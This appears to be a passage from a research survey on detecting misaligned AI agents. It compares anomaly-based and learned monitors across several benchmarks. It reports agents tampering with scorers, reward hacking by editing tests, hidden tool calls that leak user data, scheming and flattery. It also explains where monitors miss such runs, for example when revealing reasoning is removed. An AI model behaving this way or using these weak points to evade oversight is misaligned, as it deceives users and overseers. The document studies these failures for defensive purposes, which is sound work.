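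The choice of control also mattered. A control should resemble the removal as closely as possible while leaving the five patterns alone, and there are several reasonable ways to measure similarity. The audit repeated this kind of test in 34 runs with seven language models. In 33 runs, it predicted that a fairly small change in the similarity measure, at most 18% of the distance between two standard choices, would erase the measured effect.

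### Why labels of misalignment are hard to get

The Bayesian calculation needs a model of misaligned behaviour, and measuring recall needs known cases of it. Both require someone to label runs, and labels of intentional misconduct are particularly hard to get.

Misaligned behaviour can be hard to tell from merely unusual behaviour, partly because the trajectory may not show the agent's intent. Suppose an agent clearing disk space deletes a folder that holds the only copy of last month's audit log. If its reasoning includes the sentence "now nobody can check what I did", a reviewer can easily label the deletion as misaligned. Without that sentence, the same commands could come from a careless agent or a deceptive one. To tell which, the reviewer might have to see what the agent does in other situations, such as when the log is in a different folder or when deleting it would free no space.

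Adversarial testing, in which people search for misconduct that a monitor misses, has the same problem. The obvious way to make a bad run less suspicious is to remove the reasoning that reveals the agent's intent. The monitor may then miss the run, but reviewers may no longer agree that it shows intentional misconduct, so it's unclear whether the monitor made a mistake.

Misaligned runs are also rare, which makes a monitor's recall hard to measure. If ten runs in a million are misaligned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewing only the runs that a monitor flags is much more efficient, but it measures precision and not recall because it leaves out the runs the monitor missed. Researchers can instead prompt a model to misbehave and then remove the prompt from the record. However, the model may talk about its misconduct as an assigned task, which a real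 misaligned agent would have no reason to do, so recall on these runs may be a poor guide to recall on real ones.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work labelling can take even after everyone knows something went wrong. Two METR staff members and a third investigator spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of language model access, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An automated search found faked commands in 96 transcripts but missed some cases, including those of the agent that had started the message board.

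The numbers also depended on the definition. By a narrow criterion, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but the figure was about 50% under looser criteria that also covered some other ways of interfering with the scorer. These investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, which many monitors can't. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that fully investigating such an incident, including what caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

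Simulated data avoid some of this expense, since whoever writes the script knows when the misuse happens, but the labels can still be too coarse. In the CERT logs, a label applies to a whole day, and most of what an insider does on an incident day may be ordinary work. Training or testing a model on those labels would count ordinary actions, such as reading the morning's email, as misuse.

Labels based on outcomes are easier to assign and clearer. A program can check whether the audit log was off at the end of a run, and an adversarial tester can search for runs that switch it off without raising an alarm. These labels are enough if the only goal is to keep the log running, but they count accidents as misconduct and miss failed attempts. Task completion is even easier to check, but an honest agent can fail its task, and a misaligned one can complete it while also copying the user's files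 elsewhere.

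## Tests on misaligned behaviour

Real misconduct is hard to label, so researchers usually test monitors on examples they create themselves. Some train agents on a deliberately faulty reward, and others write conversations in which an assistant deceives its user.

### Agents with faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed an early test of this kind, called Polynomaly. The paper studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. In one simulation, agents drive some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down for them. This raised the average speed, even though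 the stopped cars made no progress.

In another simulation, an agent sets the level of COVID restrictions for a city, and its reward leaves out the political damage they cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, when the public could see few signs of infection. Such changes often came suddenly as networks grew, and extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted them, so Pan and colleagues turned to anomaly detection.

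A Polynomaly detector starts with a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have found acceptable, and classifies other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled these other policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions in the state the unknown policy has reached.

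Write $P$ for the unknown policy's distribution over actions, $Q$ for the trusted policy's, and $M$ for the average of the two. One measure of the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is related to surprisal, but it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Suppose the unknown policy always switches off the audit log. If the trusted policy does so with probability 0.1, the surprisal is 2.3 nats and the divergence is 0.53. If the trusted policy never does so, the surprisal is infinite, but the divergence is only 0.69. An action the trusted policy would never take therefore scores only a little higher than one it takes a tenth of the time. The Hellinger distance, the other measure Pan and colleagues used, also has an upper limit.

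Each run was summarised by either the mean or the range of these distances. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, with the number of problematic policies in brackets.

| Simulation and fault in the reward | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
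| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector has an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. Both mean-based detectors perform close to chance when the reward uses speed instead of journey time, the fault that led cars to stop on the slip road. The trusted policy for that task was a network with only four hidden units, and such a simple policy may differ from all the larger ones, whether or not their behaviour is acceptable.

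The samples are also very small. Ten policies, seven of them problematic, give only 21 pairs to compare, so the difference between 0.810 and 0.762 is a single pair. On the COVID task, the range did much better than either mean, but nobody could have known to prefer it without labels.

Polynomaly also differs from monitoring an agent in use because its detectors classify whole policies instead of single runs, and they need the unknown policy's probabilities as well as its actions. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could use a detector in training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the agent would learn to evade it unless the detector was very robust.

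### Holding back kinds of misconduct

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026, tests likelihood more directly. Existing guard models have trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that it is hard to find one missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own, using 85,164 labelled conversations that leave out seven kinds of misconduct. The prompts came from an existing collection of chats. A language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each reply was.

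The seven test sets contain 10,235 conversations. In four of them, the user's messages are unfamiliar too. One of these four contains jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, and another contains programming tasks that the assistant completes with insecure code. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks or claims that a failed call succeeded. In the "hidden tool calls" set, it uses a tool without telling the user. In one case, it emails the user's data to somebody while checking whether 17 is a prime number.

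In the remaining three sets, only the reply is unfamiliar. The assistant plots against the user in its written reasoning, flatters the user extravagantly, or steers the user towards harmful acts. To check whether the training data lacked all seven kinds of misconduct, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for them in a sample. The model flagged 7.8% of the sample for steering users towards harmful acts and under 3% for each of the other kinds. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

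The misconduct is new only relative to this later training, since the pretraining data surely contained plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly after pretraining. That is a reasonable defence of the test for guard models, which get their labels from the restricted data, but a weaker one for perplexity, because a model fine-tuned on safe chats can still predict code.

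### Two anomaly scores

One of MOOD's anomaly scores is the perplexity of the whole conversation under a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues used in a relative form on summaries. It is calculated from the model's *activations*, the internal numbers the model computes while reading. Feng and colleagues take the activations $z$ from the last layer at the last token and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the safe training conversations. The squared distance of a new conversation is $D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a conversation is 5 away from the mean on both, the first adds 25 to $D^2$ and the second adds 0.25.

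This distance is also a likelihood score. If the activations follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with that mean and covariance, their surprisal is

$$-\ln p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}D^2(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

The last two terms are the same for every conversation, so ranking conversations by distance is the same as ranking them by surprisal.

Feng and colleagues add each anomaly score to the guard model's score:

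$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false positive rate. They don't use the seven held-back sets to choose it. When they use both anomaly scores, they put the scores on a common scale and average them.

### What perplexity added

The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

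| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
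| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of these seven sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average is higher than the average of the seven sets because it includes an eighth set, of familiar unsafe conversations, where every monitor in the table catches about 91%. (An appendix gives slightly lower averages, 43.1% and 44.8%, for the last two monitors at the same false positive rate.) By either average, both anomaly scores helped. But the guard model contributes to every figure, and Feng and colleagues report no results for perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance alone. The experiment therefore measures what likelihood adds to a classifier trained on labelled misconduct, not how much misconduct likelihood would catch alone.

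Perplexity helped most on jailbreaks. One type of jailbreak writes its request in a simple cipher, and a model trained on ordinary chats assigns such text very low likelihood. Much of the gain may therefore come from strange requests rather than from the replies, but MOOD has no set of refused jailbreaks with which to measure how much.

Adding perplexity reduced the number of hidden tool calls caught from about 42 of the 1,488 conversations to one or two. Feng and colleagues examined the perplexity of individual tokens and found that the signal had been diluted. Many of the words in a flattering reply are surprising, but when a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, very few tokens stand out, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

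Dilution explains why perplexity would add nothing on these conversations, but not why recall fell. A conversation that the guard model catches on its own can drop below the new threshold only if its perplexity is lower than in the safe conversations near the threshold. This is quite plausible for tool calls, which follow a fixed format and repeat names from the instructions. They may be unfamiliar text that gets a high likelihood because it is easy to predict.

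Insecure code may also be too predictable for perplexity to flag. Feng and colleagues chose it as an example very unlike the training data, but the guard model with perplexity caught only about two of 1,998 conversations. Code is often more predictable than chat, and a security hole may consist of a few ordinary tokens. In one example, the assistant puts a user's input directly into a database command, an insecure pattern that many programmers have written.

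These failures recurred when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from two families, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With perplexity added, recall never exceeded 2.1% on either tool set or on insecure code. The published average rose for all six models, by between 0.2 and 5.4 percentage points. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gained least, and Feng and colleagues suspect they trained it with unsuitable settings.

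### Where the Mahalanobis distance gets its advantage

The Mahalanobis distance raised recall on all seven sets, including those where perplexity lowered it. It uses the activations at a single token, so it doesn't average over the conversation, although those activations can omit details from earlier text. Recall on hidden tool calls was still only 8.5%.

To see why the anomaly score helped more on some test sets, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model in two dimensions. Familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay roughly along a line. Flattery and controlling replies lay near that line, while tool deception and insecure code lay further away and gained more from the anomaly score. But these were relative gains from a recall of almost zero, so the monitor still missed nearly all of these cases. For insecure code, recall with the larger model rose from 0%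 to 3.2%.

The choice of activations mattered a great deal. When Feng and colleagues computed the distance from the pretrained model's activations, the published average was between 39.3% and 40.0%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. Only the guard model's own activations at the last token gave 44.8%. That model had learned from labelled unsafe conversations, so the distance owes most of its advantage to examples of misconduct. (They also compared the six versions on the test sets, and the best of six is likely to do a little worse on new data.)

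This weakens the usual argument for anomaly detection, that it doesn't need such examples. Another of their experiments tested the alternative, more varied labels. For each test set, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six sets. These models caught 81.6% of scheming conversations and 40.7% of those with hidden tool calls. The best anomaly-based monitors in the table caught 51.4% and 8.5%, respectively.

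Averaged over the seven sets, recall was 51.8% with more labels, against 39.2% for the guard model with both anomaly scores. This comparison somewhat favours labels because the two tool sets are similar, so learning from one helped with the other. More labels didn't help on every set. Recall was only 1.9% on insecure code, and on jailbreaks it was 61.2%, compared with 70.0% using both anomaly scores. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

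### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An anomaly score can also be expected to react to harmless novelty. Feng and colleagues tested this by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Both combined monitors used the same threshold as before, at which they flagged 1% of safe conversations in English.

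Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, still far above the intended 1%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This fix takes little work once someone has noticed the problem and checked the examples. However, the test included no misaligned conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the detector would still flag misconduct in that language after the fix.

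Another monitor avoided most of these false alarms. It asked a language model how certain it was about whether each conversation was acceptable, and combined the answer with the guard model's score. This monitor had a recall of 41.2% and flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. Combining the guard model with perplexity instead gave a recall two points higher, but the false positive rate on Swahili was ten times as high.

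False alarms matter even more when misconduct is rare, so results at stricter thresholds are important. The table gives the averages published in an appendix.

| Monitor | 0.5% false positives | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

At 2%, the Mahalanobis distance adds 12.2 percentage points to the guard model's recall, but at 0.5% it adds only 1.2. Perplexity adds 2.3 points at 0.5%, less than at the looser thresholds. A monitor for many agents might need a rate well below 0.5%, where the gain could be even smaller.

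MOOD's conversations are also much shorter than most agent runs, and averaging over a longer run would dilute a false report further. The examples Feng and colleagues print have at most a few exchanges, and many have only a question and an answer. The scheming set is also easier because its assistants write out their plans. In one example, the assistant's notes describe encouraging an angry driver to walk beside a busy road, while its reply reads as advice on calming down.

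### Reading the model's activations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is based on the idea that a model's activations might reveal when it reached an ordinary answer in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to follow two rules. The models answer as well as they can when a question mentions a character like "Alice", but use a shortcut that is only sometimes right when it mentions one like "Bob". The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

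The detector learns only from easy questions with Alice-like names. It then scores hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names, and should give the Bob-like ones higher scores. Acceptable behaviour therefore also changes between training and testing, as it would if monitored agents moved on to harder work.

The research group EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for an earlier version of its test, in which every acceptable question mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob. A detector could do well on that version by using the name alone, and adding more names made the task harder on most subjects. The table gives average AUROCs for two open language models with the larger set of names.

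| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | Not reported | 0.581 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Quantum entropy did best on both models, but it also uses the unlabelled test data to find directions along which those data vary more than the trusted examples do. It could be used to review a batch of completed runs, but not to stop the first bad one.

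The normalizing flow is the closest of these methods to plain likelihood, since it computes a density for the activations, and it did worst. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests this was probably because the flow had learned the activations of the original Llama model, and either later training or the style of the questions had shifted them. When the group instead computed the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, with the mean and covariance taken from the trusted questions, the AUROC rose to 0.737, almost the same as without the flow. So a more flexible density model gave no advantage here, and one fitted to the wrong reference data did much worse.

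Detection also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On most arithmetic tasks, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of almost exactly 1. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, slightly worse than chance. Llama had learned the shortcut for this subject, though not for some others, and answered differently for Bob-like names. Even so, the best detector reached only 0.581.

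Detection worked well when the average activations for the two kinds of name were far apart, and EleutherAI found they were closer together in Llama. This distance was only weakly related to how much the model's answers differed. A model can therefore follow an unsanctioned rule and give clearly different answers without the detector flagging its activations.

Johnston and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they would differ. The detector was at least as good when the shortcut gave the right answer, so it must have been responding to the rule the model was following, or to the name that triggered it, rather than to mistakes. That could help a monitor find bad methods before they cause harm, but the monitor could equally flag a harmless difference in the apparent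 user, much as the insider-threat model reacted to the worker's profile.

EleutherAI hoped to improve detection by estimating how much each part of the network contributed to an answer, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat those that used only the activations. The group gave the work a lower priority after the results on Llama. Johnston and colleagues think that simple anomaly detectors may serve as weak detectors where little is at stake, but that more serious uses would need better methods and better tests. Their tests used simple questions with artificial triggers, and involved faulty shortcuts rather than deliberate deception.

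### Comparing runs in groups

A judge that sees several runs together can use some of them as a baseline for the others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a benchmark unrelated to TRACER. TRACE contains 517 programming trajectories. Of these, 249 are harmless, and the rest include reward hacks, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. A coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them.

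The detectors are language models that read trajectories and explain their verdicts. They don't compute likelihoods, so their results are evidence about the choice of baseline, not about surprisal. Each model judged trajectories one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The share of harmless trajectories in a group was 25%, 50% or 90%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. This rate is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the hacked and harmless classes, not the share of hacks detected. On single trajectories, Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but low recall, flagging only real hacks but missing most of them. Its score rose by 34 percentage points on groups of ten.

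The models also became better at naming the type of hack as the share of harmless trajectories rose from 25% to 90%. This measure covers only hacks they had already detected, so it is indirect evidence about detection. Still, it fits the idea that comparison works best when most of the group behaves well, which was not the case for the agents on the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

Even with groups, the models were much better at naming hacks that follow a recognisable pattern, such as altering tests, than those that depend on context, such as misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and found that the models often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. This mistake would not affect a likelihood score, although a satisfied user might make the following messages more predictable.

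### Laboratories' own monitors

Researchers created the policies, conversations and trajectories in all these tests, and none came from agents that an AI laboratory had deployed internally or for customers. The laboratory systems that Feng and colleagues discuss, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are guard models, not likelihood monitors.

According to Johnston and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used outlier detection in 2022 to reject harmful or unusual requests, and found that larger models made anomalies easier to detect. Johnston and colleagues note that they saw the opposite, with worse detection on Llama, the more capable of their two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The Anthropic detector judged users' requests, but an agent can misbehave even when the request is ordinary.

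## Tests on agents and robots that fail at their tasks

In most experiments that score whole trajectories, researchers try to predict whether the agent will fail at its task, not whether it is misaligned. Programs can check whether a task succeeded, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of labelled runs without judging what any agent intended.

To detect either failure or misuse, a monitor has to find a few bad steps among many ordinary ones, preferably before the run ends. But a failure detector can do well by responding to signs of struggle, such as error messages, repeated attempts and dropped objects. A competent agent that misuses its position may show none of these signs.

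### Successful runs that break the rules

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, provide some evidence of how often task failure and rule-breaking occur separately. They checked 359 runs of simulated retail customer service from τ²-bench against five rules. One rule allows an agent to cancel only pending orders, and another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 runs that completed the task and in 19 of the 94 that failed.

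A perfect failure detector would therefore catch 19 of the 40 rule-breaking runs and miss the other 21. It would also flag 75 runs that failed without breaking any of the five rules. Huang and colleagues drew up the rules after inspecting failed runs, so if anything they were more likely to find violations in those runs.

In one task, a customer would rather exchange some boots than return them. One agent processes a return first, which changes the order's status and blocks the exchange. Another makes the exchange first and then processes the return. Both break the rule about order status, but only the second passes the final check. Violations like these may well be careless rather than deliberate. The shop's software allowed every action in only five of the 21 successful runs.

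### Warnings before a run ends

PrefixGuard is mainly a system for predicting failure early enough to intervene. Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on 62,227 trajectories from τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench, WebArena (tasks on websites) and SkillsBench (a varied set of agent tasks). Average trajectory length ranged from 9 to 37 steps across the benchmarks.

After each step, the system turns the action and the response into a record that includes the tool, its arguments and the result. A small neural network sorts the record into one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network then updates the estimated probability that the run will fail within the next $H$ steps. The training labels come only from final outcomes. With $H=3$, only the last few steps of a failed run count as positive examples, while with $H=\infty$ all of them do.

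Two of the methods PrefixGuard was compared with, DeepLog and LogBERT, are likelihood monitors. DeepLog predicts each event from the ones before it, while LogBERT hides some of the events and predicts them from the rest. Both were trained only on successful runs, and their score was the mean surprisal of the events, because DeepLog's usual rule gave too few distinct scores to set a threshold. A third method, PPM-LSTM, learns from outcomes as PrefixGuard does, but takes only the name and status of each tool as input.

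The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for predicting whether a run will eventually fail. A random score would have an area equal to the proportion of test examples that come from failed runs.

| Benchmark | Random score | LogBERT | DeepLog | PPM-LSTM | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.953 |
| τ²-bench | 0.434 | 0.419 | 0.534 | 0.720 | 0.855 |
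| SkillsBench | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.967 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.886 | 0.963 |

LogBERT scored worse than random on three of the four benchmarks, and so did DeepLog on Terminal-Bench. With thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs, DeepLog flagged 18% to 56% of failed runs. LogBERT flagged 8% to 15% of failed runs, not much more than the 6% to 10% of successful runs it flagged. PrefixGuard with $H=\infty$ flagged 66% to 88% of failed runs.

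PrefixGuard also warned much earlier than DeepLog. On average, 40% to 62% of the run remained at its first alarm, compared with 5% to 8% for DeepLog, counting missed runs as 0%. Another anomaly detector, which looks for unusual combinations of event counts, caught every failed run on three benchmarks. But only 4% to 8% of the run remained at its first alarm, so its warnings would have been little use to anyone hoping to step in.

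PrefixGuard receives more information about each step than its competitors, so its lead over DeepLog doesn't measure the value of outcome labels alone. PPM-LSTM is better evidence of that value, because it receives very little information about each step and still beat both likelihood monitors on every benchmark.

One of the failed runs suggests why surprisal did so badly. A customer's phone can't send picture messages, and the agent tries one repair after another but never makes the one that matters, which is changing the network mode from 2G. Most of the repairs it tries would be normal in a successful run, and an omission hardly affects mean surprisal over common events.

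However, every task in the test set also appears in the training set, so PrefixGuard may partly have learned which tasks are hard. An alarm early in a run could therefore reflect a difficult task rather than a mistake, which would help predict failure but wouldn't help find misconduct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on new tasks or agents.

### Mistakes that researchers put there

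PrefixGuard's data contained failures that agents made themselves, while *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used GPT-5 to insert one to three invalid steps into good trajectories. In one example, an agent looking up new music closes the music app halfway through.

Advani first tried three standard unsupervised detectors. Each step became an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detectors flagged trajectories whose average embedding was unusual. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.69, and the other two scored 0.55 and 0.53. About 46% of the test trajectories contained inserted steps, so a monitor that flagged every trajectory would have scored 0.63.

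Advani's own model, which checks whether the steps suit the task and whether it can reconstruct their sequence, scored 0.92. It scored 0.82 with only the first check and 0.75 with only the second. Advani trained it only on good trajectories, using trajectories from other tasks as examples of a mismatch, but chose the threshold using some of GPT-5's anomalies. Its advantage therefore came mostly from using the task and the order of the steps rather than from labelled anomalies. This is more encouraging for likelihood monitoring than the PrefixGuard results, because a reference model can also use the task and the history.

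The test was probably easy, though, because the wrong steps that GPT-5 added may not resemble mistakes an agent would make. Advani also admits a risk of circularity. The model also caught 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

*TrajAD* shows how labelled examples can improve anomaly detection, but it didn't test any likelihood score. The researchers altered one step in each of about 32,000 expert trajectories and had a language model write the rest of the run. Some of these runs fail, while others complete the task inefficiently or continue when they should stop. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on these examples raised its F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, from 70.4% to 81.8%. It also increased how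 often the model identified the faulty step, from 5.5% to 53.8%.

When the researchers left all tasks that involve acting in a physical environment out of the training data, fine-tuning on the labels still raised the F1 score on those tasks from 70.9% to 83.1%. But the same procedure had created the errors in both the training tasks and the held-out tasks, whereas MOOD held back whole kinds of misconduct.

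### The surprisal of a robot's movements

Some robots allow a more direct test of surprisal. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model, OpenVLA, encodes each movement as a series of tokens, so each movement has a surprisal under the model that produced it.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested this on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. OpenVLA completed 51% of its runs. The monitor scored each movement by the maximum or mean surprisal of its tokens and raised an alarm if the score crossed a threshold set on successful runs. The experimenters tested the entropy of OpenVLA's predictions in the same way. They compared these scores with a learned detector, trained on seven of the tasks and tested on new runs of those tasks and on the other three.

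The results below are balanced accuracies, the average of recall and the proportion of successful runs that the monitor leaves unflagged. Chance is 0.5.

| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| Mean entropy | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Learned detector | 0.852 | 0.834 |

No surprisal or entropy score did noticeably better than chance. The learned detector beat the better of the two surprisal scores by 0.35 on familiar tasks and 0.31 on new ones.

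The detector reads OpenVLA's internal activations and gives each step a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. Its training labels say only whether a run failed, not when things went wrong. For each pair of a failed run and a successful one, training reduces

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right),$$

which is zero once the worst step of the failed run outscores the worst step of the successful run by a margin $m$. A second term encourages higher scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run than before it. Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure worked much worse, with a balanced accuracy 19 percentage points lower, because most of those steps were fine.

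OpenVLA's activations therefore contain much information about failure that is missing from the probabilities of its chosen tokens. The comparison isn't quite even, since the learned detector had examples of failure and the surprisal scores didn't. The surprisal results also come from a single policy in one simulator. The learned detector also did well on a real robot arm, with balanced accuracies between 0.914 and 0.972, but the policy there doesn't produce its movements as tokens.

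### Confident mistakes

A likely reason for the poor results is that surprisal under an agent's own policy mostly measures how uncertain the policy is. It can therefore miss a bad movement that the policy is confident in.

Suppose a robot closes its gripper three centimetres to the left of a mug, and its policy gives that movement a probability of 0.95, which is a surprisal of 0.05 nats. Another robot can go around a bottle equally well on either side and chooses one at random, with a surprisal of 0.69 nats. A monitor would rate the second robot as more suspicious. If a policy always takes its most probable movement, the surprisal can be high only when no movement has a high probability.

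Some policies may even be most confident where they know least, like the networks that Rudner and colleagues fitted to demonstrations.

The failures that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes are consistent with confident error. In one, the robot picks up the wrong object, drops it and stops. In another, it puts down the mug and drifts away without closing the microwave. But the paper doesn't report the surprisal of these movements, so this explanation is an inference. The scores could also be near chance because successful runs contain just as much indecision as failed ones.

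Own-policy surprisal may do better for text-based agents. TRACER's results hint at this, but TRACER combines surprisal with other signals.

### Scoring the situation instead

A monitor can also ask whether the robot's situation looks like those in successful runs. If $O_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the movement it chooses, the two quantities are

$$-\ln \pi(A_t \mid O_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln p_{\text{success}}(O_t).$$

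A monitor can measure the surprisal of an action under the acting policy, or the surprisal of the situation under a model of successful runs. For example, when a robot's gripper misses a mug, it rises empty while the mug stays on the table. The policy may assign high probability to its next movement, but few successful runs contain that scene.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a system called FAIL-Detect on this idea. It learns from successful runs only. They fitted a normalizing flow to the camera features and robot positions in those runs. If the flow turns observation $O$ into noise $Z$, the log density of the observation is

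$$\ln p(O) = \ln p(Z) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial Z}{\partial O}\right|.$$

The last term accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space around the observation, and it is hard to estimate when an observation consists of many numbers. One of their scores, lopO, uses the whole expression, and another, logpZO, drops the last term. The flow turns observations from successful runs into approximately standard normal noise, so $\ln p(Z)$ is a constant minus half of $\|Z\|^2$, and the monitor can use $\|Z\|^2$ as its score. With 100 dimensions, the scores of ordinary observations would average 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and a score of 150 would stand out.

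Without the term, logpZO is no longer the likelihood of the observation. It still has the typical-set problem, because it treats noise near zero as the most normal. It uses only the latest two observations, so a robot that kept repeating an ordinary part of the task might never trigger it.

The threshold changes during the run, since a score that is normal while a robot handles a towel may be strange while it is still reaching for one. FAIL-Detect sets it by conformal prediction, a method for choosing thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the same kind of threshold and sets out the calculation. Some successful runs provide the mean score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $\sigma_t$ at each step. For every other successful run $j$ in the calibration set, the method finds the largest deviation at any step,

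$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

and chooses $h$ so that only a share $\alpha$ of these deviations exceed it. The alarm goes off when a score passes $\mu_t + h\sigma_t$. For example, if $h$ is 1.2, a step with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a threshold of 2.6, while one with a mean of 6 and a spread of 2 has a threshold of 8.4.

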